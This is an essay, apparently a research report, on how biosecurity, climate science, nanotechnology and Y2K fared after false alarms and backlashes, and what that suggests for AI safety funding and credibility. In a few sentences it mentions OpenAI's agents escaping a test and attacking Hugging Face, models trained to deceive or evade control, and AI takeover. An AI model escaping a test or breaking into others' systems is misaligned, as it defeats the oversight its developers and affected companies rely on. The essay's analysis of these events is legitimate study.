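The dispute over gain-of-function research is a backlash against the scientists themselves. This research gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily, usually to learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Fouchier told the journal *Science* that his version was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He later stressed that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died.

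An American advisory board asked both teams to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, then changed its mind. Flu researchers voluntarily paused the experiments for about a year. The two papers were published in full in 2012.

Laboratory accidents restarted the argument over gain-of-function research in 2014, when the CDC admitted that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Many of the critics were epidemiologists who wanted more preparation for pandemics but thought the experiments could start one. That October the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later exempted ten of them. The government lifted the pause in December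 2017 and introduced a special review for risky proposals. The backlash restricted a small group of experiments but not most research on the same viruses.

COVID-19 turned this dispute among specialists into a partisan one. American grants had supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the city where the pandemic began, and many Republicans concluded that the virus had escaped from a laboratory there. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from.

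On 5 May 2025, one day before stricter rules from the Biden administration were due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that replaced them. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and paused it elsewhere until the White House wrote a new policy. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The order defined this research broadly enough to cover much ordinary work on how germs resist drugs or cause disease. By July the NIH had identified dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, for possible suspension. The White House then missed its 120-day deadline for the new policy, so laboratories had to plan without knowing what would be allowed.

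Supporters of the order could cite real accidents, and a ban on making pandemic viruses more dangerous may well save lives. But the later restrictions covered more than the experiments that had started the dispute. Scientists who study a disease to prevent it can lose their funding because the public no longer distinguishes them from the few who take the largest risks.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

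Biosecurity specialists get feedback that AI safety researchers mostly lack. By the end of 1976 everyone could see that swine flu had not spread. In 2010 some people thought governments worried too much about pandemics, and COVID-19 showed otherwise ten years later. Researchers can also count deaths from an outbreak and use them to improve the next forecast. If an AI takeover ended human control, people would have no later chance to apply what they learned. Smaller incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, do provide evidence, but researchers have no agreed method for using them to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe. People may therefore disagree about whether the alarm over AI is justified for much longer than they could with influenza.

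Biodefence also started with a much larger budget than AI safety. The United States was already spending around half a billion dollars a year on civilian biodefence before the anthrax letters, through agencies with permanent staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies of its kind, has about £60 million. A hostile government would have much less AI safety spending to cut, but fewer officials, contractors and hospitals would defend it.

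Biosecurity and AI safety research are both vulnerable because each depends heavily on one large funder. Between 2014 and 2018, the American government provided 61% of the funding for developers of products against emerging diseases. In 2024 it was the largest funder for ten of the 13 diseases that the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat tracks, and it paid for almost all the research on Marburg and MERS. When it changed its priorities in 2025, no other government made up the difference. AI safety research depends in a similar way on Coefficient Giving, and if a few people there changed their minds, that could do more damage than a long decline in public interest.

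The French masks also suggest the danger that an old stockpile can look like preparedness until someone tests it. Safety methods that worked on earlier AI models can likewise fail on newer ones. Even if a field kept its budget after an alarm, it would have to keep checking that what it had bought still worked.

AI safety researchers could also face a dispute like the one over gain-of-function research. Some train models to deceive or evade control so they can study how to prevent it, and the companies that warn about superintelligence are trying to build it. After a serious accident, lawmakers might restrict both kinds of work with one broad rule. Researchers have a good argument for an exemption if they make it before an accident, because a small model trained to misbehave in a test, unlike a virus, usually can't start a catastrophe by escaping.

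## What happened to climate science after its attention peaks and backlashes?

Climate science's main conclusions held up through several collapses in news coverage and a long campaign against its researchers, and for most of that time so did its funding. But in the United States, climate policy and eventually climate research came to depend on which party governs. The "Climategate" emails of 2009, the best-known attack on the field, were probably not the main reason for this.

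### News coverage since 1988

In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that human activity was already warming the planet. Boykoff and Boykoff (2007) studied American newspaper and television coverage of climate change from 1988 to 2004 and found that ordinary journalistic habits had distorted it. Reporters wanted personalities, drama and novelty, but a slow rise in temperature offers little new from week to week. They also tried to balance scientists with critics.

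Comparable worldwide figures for media coverage of climate change begin in 2004. The University of Colorado's Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) counts items that mention climate change or global warming in 131 news outlets in 59 countries. *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (MeCCO, 2025) ranks the years from 2004 to 2025. Coverage was highest in 2021, followed by 2022, 2023, 2019, 2007 and 2009. The top ten years were 2007 to 2009 and 2019 to 2025.

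Media coverage of climate change in 2025 was 14% lower than in 2024 and 38% lower than in 2021, but still higher than in any year from 2010 to 2018. This fits Downs's expectation that a problem keeps some of the attention it gains, though that may change if coverage keeps falling. MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026) reports that coverage in the first eight months of 2026 was 25% lower than in the same months of 2025. If the whole year were 25% lower, coverage in 2026 would be about 47% of the 2021 peak (0.62 × 0.75).

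Climate coverage moved closer to the previous year's level as the year went on. It was 38% below that level in March, but only 9% below in July and 2% below in August, according to MeCCO's *The fog of war* (2026). By August, heat, drought and wildfires had struck Europe, and European coverage that month was a third higher than a year before.

Coverage fell even though 2025 was the third-warmest year on record. MeCCO's head, Max Boykoff, suggests several reasons in CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). Newsrooms have shrunk, the Trump administration generates a lot of competing news, and editors may sense that readers are tired of the subject. He also thinks some journalists hesitate to connect a fire or flood with climate change because the science has become so political. He has not tested how much each reason matters.

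AI now gets much more news coverage than climate change. The phrase "climate change" appeared in 2.4% of American online news items in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025, according to Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026). In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) used a different sample of more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that about 10% of coverage mentioned AI. Most of those items probably weren't about AI's dangers.

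### Research money was steadier than the news

The US Global Change Research Program coordinates climate research across federal agencies and has published funding totals for most years since 1989. Much of the money pays for NASA satellites.

| Period | News attention | Federal climate research budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 to 1995 | A new issue after Hansen's testimony | Rose from $134 million to $1.76 billion |
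| 1995 to 2008 | Coverage reached a record in 2007 | Stayed between about $1.65 billion and $2 billion |
| 2010 to 2012 | A slump after Climategate and the Copenhagen summit | Rose from about $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion |
| 2025 to 2026 | Falling | Congress rejected most of the deep cuts that the White House proposed |

Part of the first rise came from agencies counting more of their existing work as climate research. Even so, the first wave of attention left a lasting institution. The Senate passed the Global Change Research Act unanimously in 1990, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. The Act gave the programme a legal basis and requires a national climate assessment every four years.

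The second wave of attention did much less for research. Prices rose by about 41% between 1995 and 2008 while the budget rose by 4%, so the budget bought roughly a quarter less in 2008 than in 1995, even though coverage had set a record the year before. The budget then grew while coverage slumped and the field's reputation was supposedly badly damaged. Barack Obama's election probably explains that growth better than press coverage does.

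Other governments' budgets are hard to compare because each counts different things. The European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, Horizon Europe, has a budget of €95.5 billion, and the EU aims to spend 35% of it on climate goals. That comes to almost €5 billion a year, but it includes batteries and cleaner factories as well as climate science. The EU settled the programme near the peak of media coverage, and the budget runs for seven years regardless of later coverage.

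In 2016 the head of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, planned to cut around a hundred posts in ocean and climate research, arguing that scientists had already proved that the climate was changing and should now work on how to respond. After thousands of scientists protested, the agency made smaller cuts and set up a new climate centre.

### What the Climategate emails said

In November 2009, less than three weeks before the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails and other documents from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit maintains one of the main records of global temperature. Critics said the emails showed that scientists had exaggerated global warming, suppressed research they disagreed with, and conspired to delete messages that people had requested under freedom of information law.

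The most famous email was ten years old. Phil Jones, the unit's director, wrote in 1999 that he had used a "trick" from a paper by the American climatologist Michael Mann to "hide the decline". The decline was in some of the tree-ring records that scientists partly rely on to estimate temperatures from before the age of thermometers. After about 1960, those records fell while measured temperatures rose. Many people thought Jones meant a decline in temperature. In a graph for the cover of a report, he had replaced the misleading end of the tree-ring series with thermometer readings and had not marked the join.

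Researchers had already discussed the tree-ring problem in published papers, so Jones was not hiding it from his colleagues. But it was fair to object to the graph, because its readers couldn't have known to ask about the problem. If some trees failed to record the warming of the late twentieth century, they may also have missed warm periods in the Middle Ages.

Several inquiries followed:

| Inquiry | Reported | Main findings |
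|---|---|---|
| House of Commons science committee | March 2010 | Jones's scientific reputation was intact, but the university had supported a culture of withholding information |
| Panel led by Lord Oxburgh | April 2010 | No deliberate malpractice in 11 papers, though the unit should have worked with statisticians |
| Pennsylvania State University | February and July 2010 | Cleared Mann on all four charges |
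| Review led by Sir Muir Russell | July 2010 | The scientists' honesty was not in doubt, but they had not been open enough, and the 1999 graph was misleading |
| US National Science Foundation's inspector general | August 2011 | No evidence of research misconduct by Mann |

The University of East Anglia had commissioned the Oxburgh and Russell inquiries itself, which gave critics a reason to distrust them. But to check the temperature record without relying on anyone's word, Russell's team downloaded public weather-station data, wrote its own program in less than two days, and got much the same temperature curve as Jones's unit.

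Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had been troubled by the emails. He built a new temperature record from far more stations than earlier groups had used. A foundation set up by the oil billionaire Charles Koch provided part of the money. In 2011 Muller announced that the earlier groups had been right about the warming.

The charge about freedom of information was the most accurate. In 2008 Jones had asked Mann to delete emails about a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Britain's information regulator said the university had not handled requests as the law required, but the time limit for prosecution had passed.

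That winter, the IPCC also admitted that its 2007 report was wrong to say that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the United Nations ordered a review of the panel's procedures. Meanwhile, Jones and other scientists received death threats, and Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma called for criminal investigations of 17 researchers.

### Did the emails change people's minds?

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared a survey of 2,164 American adults from autumn 2008 with one of 1,001 taken around New Year 2010. Between the two surveys, the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, the share who were worried about it fell from 63% to 50%, and trust in scientists as a source on the subject fell by nine points to 74%.

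Only 29% of respondents to the second survey had heard of the emails, and about a quarter had followed the story at all. Of that quarter, 47% said the story had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, and 53% said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists.

Those answers put a rough upper limit on the effect. Multiplying 47% by a quarter gives about 12% of the public. Even if all of them had believed in global warming before the emails, they couldn't account for the whole 14-point fall, and many were probably doubters already. Among those who followed the story, 80% of conservatives but only 9% of liberals reported losing trust. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the best single predictor of losing trust was an individualistic outlook, which tends to go with dislike of government regulation.

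Other polls had found belief in global warming falling months before the emails became public. Unemployment had reached about 10%, and newspapers had been covering the subject less since 2007. Leiserowitz and colleagues concluded that the scandal deepened an existing decline, which seems about right. By May 2011, belief in warming had regained half of its loss, rising to 64%.

William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches in English, Chinese and Spanish from 2004 to 2013 to track public interest in climate change. Kelly (2014) describes their study for Princeton University in *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science*. Searches for "climategate" halved every six days and fell to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's extramarital affair faded at the same rate. People searched for "global warming hoax"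 less often in the year after the two climate scandals than in the year before.

The two studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. Searches measure people's curiosity at the time, while surveys measure what they believe after it has faded. A week or two of reading can change a belief for years. If searches kept halving every six days, they would have fallen to about 3% of their peak a month later, around the time of the second survey, but the people who had followed the story still said it had affected them.

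Each study is also weak where the other is stronger. Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed people only once, soon after the emails appeared, and asked them to judge how they had been affected, which people do badly. Anderegg and Goldsmith tracked searches for years but couldn't tell why people were searching. Someone who types "global warming hoax" may be looking for a rebuttal. In Kelly's account, Goldsmith said the results suggested no long-term change in scepticism. He was more careful when he spoke to the website Carbon Brief. In its article *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism*, Hope (2014) points out that Anderegg and Goldsmith themselves wrote that their data give no insight into changes of opinion.

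DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) reports a study which found that a small group of sceptical bloggers wrote more and more about the Climategate emails after the public had forgotten them. Politicians could still find the accusation on these blogs long after the inquiries had answered it.

### How climate change became a party issue

Climate change did not start out as a partisan subject, as the unanimous Senate vote of 1990 suggests. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party membership predicted people's environmental concern better each time. The parties' supporters moved apart only as they learned about the issue and where their leaders stood, so teaching people more about climate change would not necessarily have brought them together.

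Companies had funded efforts to cast doubt on climate science from the beginning. Oil, coal and car firms backed the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed limits on emissions from 1989 until 2002, and conservative think tanks published many of the books that disputed the science. Republican leaders were still divided in 2008, when their presidential candidate, John McCain, wanted a cap on emissions. In April 2011, only one House Republican voted for an amendment stating that climate change was real and largely caused by people.

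*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern for 2002 to 2010. To find out what moved the index, it compared it with extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, campaigning, the behaviour of political leaders and the state of the economy. Political leaders and the economy mattered most. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress spoke up for action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. News coverage mattered too, but it largely followed the politicians and the economy. Extreme weather had no effect on overall opinion, and scientific information had very little.

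Nine years of quarterly data give only 36 observations, which is not many for separating so many influences that often move together. A recession, a cold winter and a fight in Congress all came at about the same time. The weather result also predates the worst recent heat waves, although the European summer of 2026 has so far given stronger evidence that heat affects newspaper coverage than that it affects public opinion.

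Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, examined why Republicans became so much more sceptical of climate change. They used nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 and had software identify politicians' messages in news coverage. Scepticism, including among Republicans, was linked especially to messages from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula think Republicans saw Democratic leaders adopt the cause and reacted against it. Their experiment with 3,000 Americans gave further evidence that party cues caused some of the reaction.

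This is compatible with Brulle and colleagues' finding that Democrats' statements raised concern. Suppose Democratic speeches raise concern by six points among the 60% of people who are not Republicans and lower it by four points among the 40% who are. Average concern still rises by two points (0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4), so an advocate who watches only the average would think the speeches had worked, even though the two groups had moved ten points further apart.

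The theory also explains why Republicans grew more sceptical of climate science even as the news gave readers fewer reasons to doubt it. More readers were learning which party cared about the issue. Stecula and Merkley (2019), in *Framing Climate Change*, examined leading American newspapers and the Associated Press from 1988 to 2014 and found that emphasis on scientific uncertainty and on the economic cost of action had declined.

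Al Gore is the hardest case to judge. His film helped bring coverage to its 2007 peak, and the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, according to Gallup figures given by The Journalist's Resource. By 2010 it had fallen to 28%. Gore had also been the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, so the film won many people over to the cause but also linked it to the Democratic Party in Republicans' minds.

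But Democrats tend to talk about the climate most when they have a bill to pass, which is also when companies campaign hardest and voters think about the price of petrol. Some Republicans may have been reacting more to the proposed remedy than to the speaker. In a 2014 experiment, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave people the same warming forecast with different solutions. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the solution was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology.

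Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to whether they accepted evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, the pattern should be the same for both subjects. Politicians argue about the climate constantly and seldom mention evolution, so the doubt about climate more likely came from them.

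### Standing survived, policy did not settle

Climate scientists became more confident after the scandal. In 2007 the IPCC put the probability that human activity had caused most of the recent warming at more than 90%. It raised this to at least 95% in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal". Its main scientific report cited about 9,200 publications in 2013 and more than 14,000 in 2021, so the backlash did not stop people from entering the field or funders from paying them. About 70% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey trust scientists for news about the climate, compared with 23% who trust politicians, according to WAMC's *Less climate news despite more climate trouble* (2026).

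American climate policy has gone back and forth. On 7 December 2009, at the height of the Climategate email scandal, the Environmental Protection Agency declared that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which allowed it to regulate them. Opponents cited the emails and asked the agency to reconsider, but it refused, and a federal court upheld the declaration in 2012. The second Trump administration repealed it in February 2026. The United States has also joined the Paris climate agreement twice, under Democratic presidents, and left it twice, under Donald Trump.

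Until 2025, research was better protected than policy, because members of Congress from both parties defended laboratories and satellites. In April 2025, the second Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 scientists who were writing the next national climate assessment. It also proposed a 2026 budget that would close the research office of NOAA, the national weather and ocean agency, and cut NASA's Earth science by more than half. In December, it said it would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which the White House budget director called a source of "climate alarmism".

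The Republican-controlled Congress refused most of the proposed cuts in January 2026, reducing NASA's science budget by about 1% instead of the 47% the White House wanted. But an administration can do a lot of damage without changing the total budget, by dismissing staff, cancelling grants or breaking up an institution that took decades to build. The timing of the cuts followed an election rather than the news slump, which was by then in its fourth year, or Climategate, which was 16 years old.

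### Where AI differs

Oil companies mostly told the public they had little to worry about, even when the companies' own researchers disagreed. A 2023 study led by Geoffrey Supran found that 63% to 83% of the warming projections Exxon's scientists made from 1977 to 2003 proved accurate, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. By contrast, several heads of AI companies have said publicly that their products could end in catastrophe. Their warnings make it harder to dismiss the alarm as hostility to the industry, but they also let critics treat it as advertising, which critics could not have done with a warning from Exxon.

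AI safety researchers also depend on the industry in a way that climate scientists never did. Russell's team could check Jones's temperature record with public data and two days of programming. An outsider who doubts a company's report on its most advanced model usually needs the company's permission to test it, and there is no measurement of the chance of extinction to reproduce. If someone published a thousand embarrassing emails from an AI safety team, the team might be as innocent as Jones and find it much harder to prove.

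Elections threaten funding for AI safety research less than funding for American climate research, because most of the traceable money for AI safety comes from philanthropists rather than Congress.

The parties have not yet divided over AI as they have over the climate, even though President Trump has put both dangers on his list of hoaxes. The best-known warnings about AI came from scientists and company heads, at a time when neither party was identified with the cause. Merkley and Stecula's results suggest that it is worth trying to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue. A Democratic leader who takes it up brings votes and attention, but may also lead Republicans to oppose it. The climate movement did not notice that effect while its average poll numbers were rising.

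## Do false alarms and hostile campaigns permanently discredit a warning?

A false alarm usually reduces trust in later warnings but rarely destroys it. The fear of runaway nanotechnology did lose credibility, mainly because leading chemists rejected the science behind it. Neither failed forecasts nor the president's attacks have so far discredited warnings about AI, although Democrats and Republicans now differ over how serious the danger is.

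### Do people stop listening?

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory for *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then warned them again. He used their heart rates and other signs of fear to judge how much they believed the second warning. He also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore credibility.

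American tornado warnings offer a more realistic test than fear in a laboratory, because people must decide whether to take shelter and about three in four warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. They used casualties from 1986 to 2004 and adjusted for factors such as each tornado's strength. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

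If forecasters wait for stronger signs before issuing a warning, they raise fewer false alarms but also miss more tornadoes and give people less time. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the two effects roughly cancel out. Forecasters later raised their threshold anyway, and Simmons saw merit in the change when interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

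Survey results are less worrying. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states. People's impressions of how often warnings were false bore no relation to their county's actual false alarm ratio, which also did not predict whether they had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to have acted.

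These surveys could easily have missed a real effect. The average false-alarm ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. Comparing counties where warnings were nearly always false with counties where they were always false reveals little about what would happen if forecasters were right half the time. The surveys also left out people who ignored a warning and died. Simmons and Sutter did count deaths, but they couldn't tell whether the victims had heard a warning and dismissed it.

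LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, ran an experiment in which they controlled the number of false alarms. Participants decided, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid that sometimes recommended salt unnecessarily. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the study had 354 participants and found a real but moderate cry-wolf effect. Slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost did, and it also improved their decisions.

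Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in the summer of 1996. They found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little influence on whether people left for the second. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger's team in which failing to warn of tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, as did false alarms.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI. Tornado warnings come from one government agency, and everyone learns within about an hour whether they were right. Warnings about AI come from rival companies, campaigners and professors, and may take decades to check. The benefit of giving a probability seems more likely to carry over, because someone who hears "a 10% chance" knows that the event may not happen.

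### What should a non-event do to belief?

Suppose someone warns that AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. If the warning is right, three quiet years in a row have a probability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If there is no risk at all, three quiet years are certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the odds on the warning by the ratio of those two probabilities:

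new odds = old odds × (chance of quiet if the warning is right ÷ chance of quiet if there is no risk)

The odds therefore fall to 73% of what they were. If the warning had given a 90% chance of disaster by a date that has now passed, the odds would fall to 10% of what they were. The table shows the effect on someone who started with a belief of 50%.

| Warning | Quiet period | Chance of the quiet if the warning is right | Belief afterwards |
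|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 10 years | 0.90 | 47% |
| 10% a year | 3 years | 0.73 | 42% |
| 10% a year | 10 years | 0.35 | 26% |
| 90% by a set date | The date passes | 0.10 | 9% |

One missed deadline damages a warning that gave a 90% chance of disaster by that date about as much as 22 quiet years would damage a warning that gave a 10% chance each year. Sceptics overreact if they treat three uneventful years as a refutation of the 10% warning, and campaigners underreact if they dismiss a missed deadline.

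Many real warnings about AI concern dangers that would start only when systems reach some level of ability. The absence of harm before that point is not evidence against these warnings. This makes them hard to refute, so critics can fairly ask what the level is.

Years without a disaster can also contain warning signs. Suppose a worried researcher had given a 30% chance that AI agents would escape a test and break into another company by mid-2026, and a sceptic had given 10%. OpenAI's agents then did so at Hugging Face. This triples the odds that the researcher's view is right rather than the sceptic's, which more than offsets the evidence from three years without a disaster. The percentages are invented, but people on both sides could have written down real ones beforehand.

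Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people may underestimate the risk of extinction, because anyone alive to look back will see a history without it. They called this effect the "anthropic shadow". The philosopher Teruji Thomas has since argued that the shadow is an illusion, and that survival counts as evidence in the ordinary way. If Thomas is right, the table applies to extinction as well as to smaller disasters.

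### GPT-2 and forecasts that have come due

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a version about a twelfth of the full size because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

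OpenAI had called the delay an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision. Many headlines turned this into an AI "too dangerous to release", and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. The months without serious misuse were weaker evidence against OpenAI's tentative warning than against the headlines. OpenAI gave no probability, but if its staff saw a one-in-five chance of serious misuse soon after release, its absence should have lowered the odds that they were right by only a fifth. Readers who took the headlines to mean a 90% chance had reason to cut the odds that the headlines were right to a tenth of their earlier value.

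The months before November are weak evidence because few people had a model that good. Two researchers from Brown University did release a copy of similar size in August, and no obvious harm followed. The feared harm came later, with better models. By 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than a thousand unreliable sites full of machine-written articles. OpenAI had roughly predicted the kind of misuse but was wrong, or at least early, to expect it from GPT-2. Critics still cite GPT-2 when a company holds a model back, but the episode did not prevent a far larger alarm four years later.

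Some warnings about AI came with dates. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. That period ended in 2023, but he also wrote in the essay that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so critics can cite 2023 as the deadline and defenders can cite 2030.

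In November 2014, Elon Musk posted an online comment, which he soon deleted, putting the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended in 2024. He didn't say how likely it was or what would count as seriously dangerous, so nobody can calculate how much credibility he should have lost.

Geoffrey Hinton made a clearer mistake in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His mistake is a reason to discount his dates, but it is weaker evidence against his argument that people may lose control of machines cleverer than themselves, because that argument doesn't depend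 on how soon AI changes hospitals.

Reassuring forecasts can also be tested against events. In the 2022 study that produced the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction by AI, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That result should shift the odds towards the experts by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. This is only one question, though, and the institute that ran the study found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about extinction.

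### Grey goo

Biosecurity and climate science both lasted, and comparing only survivors would make false alarms and scandals look fairly harmless. Concern about molecular nanotechnology did not last.

The American engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea to a wide audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each assembler copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one would become about 68 billion in ten hours (2³⁶). If such machines escaped and fed on ordinary matter, they might consume all life on Earth. Drexler called this the "gray goo" problem.

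The fear reached a wide audience in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that self-copying technologies could end humanity. The same year, the American government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme ranging from new materials to medicine. Scientists who hoped for funding from the initiative had good reason to distance themselves from warnings of human extinction.

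Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had campaigned for the programme, led the attack. He argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work because their "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In their last published exchange, in December 2003, Smalley told him, "You and people around you have scared our children."

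That month President George W. Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The House had wanted a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's subject, but the final law required one on "molecular self-assembly", a more conventional branch of chemistry. In a 2006 review, the National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict what Drexler's machines would be able to do. They recommended funding experiments that might settle the question, but little money followed.

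Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010. Spending on research into its health and environmental effects also grew, from about $35 million in 2005 to roughly $100 million in 2012, but that research dealt with problems such as toxic particles. Drexler had made the field famous, but almost none of the money went to research on the danger he had described. An AI safety budget could likewise grow every year while less and less of it goes to research on losing control of AI.

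Some of Drexler's supporters blame the funding contest. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall argued that established scientists took over the name "nanotechnology" and shut out the people who had set the programme's ambitions. Smalley had an interest in the outcome, but his objection was also scientific, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book. Drexler himself weakened the alarm in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix wrote that nanotechnology would not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves, so grey goo was unlikely to happen by accident. The case is therefore poor evidence that a hostile campaign can destroy a sound warning.

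The researcher Ben Garfinkel recalled in a 2022 essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, at about 20, had expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. Yudkowsky has since disowned his writing from that period. The failed forecast should lower confidence in his early judgement a good deal. It should lower confidence in his later arguments about AI somewhat less, because those rest on different premises.

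People from the nanotechnology circle kept working on extreme risks but turned to AI. Drexler joined the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and wrote about how to make advanced AI safe. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, now makes grants for AI safety.

### The millennium bug

Many people also remember the Y2K computer bug as a false alarm. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 their software might take "00" to mean 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. Organisations around the world spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, including about $8.5 billion by American federal agencies.

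Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began. The United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women before staff noticed the error in May. Millions of other people saw no failures, and many decided that consultants had invented the problem.

A quiet New Year was weak evidence about whether the Y2K bug had been dangerous. Suppose there was a 90% chance of serious trouble without repairs, and repairs removed 95% of that danger. The chance of trouble after repairs would be 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, leaving a 95.5% chance of a quiet night. If the bug was harmless, that chance would be 100%. A quiet night is almost equally likely either way, so observing one barely changes the odds between the two theories.

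Countries and organisations that made few repairs provide better evidence. Italy, Russia, and many small firms and schools started late and spent little, but they also had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin therefore argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been wasted. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries relied less on computers and benefited when software suppliers elsewhere corrected their products. The comparison still suggests that many organisations could have waited and fixed what broke, although the failure at the Sheffield hospital shows that some systems did need fixing.

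The Y2K bug's reputation as a false alarm did little damage to the people who had fought it. John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, later ran the IRS, whereas the head of the CDC lost his post after the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. Governments went on to spend much more on computer security. The damage may have been limited partly because the alarm had a fixed end. The work was finished by the spring of 2000, so a disappointed public had no research field to stop funding.

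AI safety has no such date, and if safety research succeeded, its effect would be even harder to assess. Quiggin could compare countries that prepared with countries that didn't. Most of the world uses AI models from the same few companies, so if safety research prevents a disaster, it will probably prevent it for everyone, leaving no unprotected group for comparison.

### Have the parties divided over AI?

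President Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September 2026 gave Republicans a party cue like the ones that helped divide Americans over climate change. A clean test of their effect would ask Republicans and Democrats the same question before and after that date, but pollsters mostly changed their questions, so the comparison below is rough.

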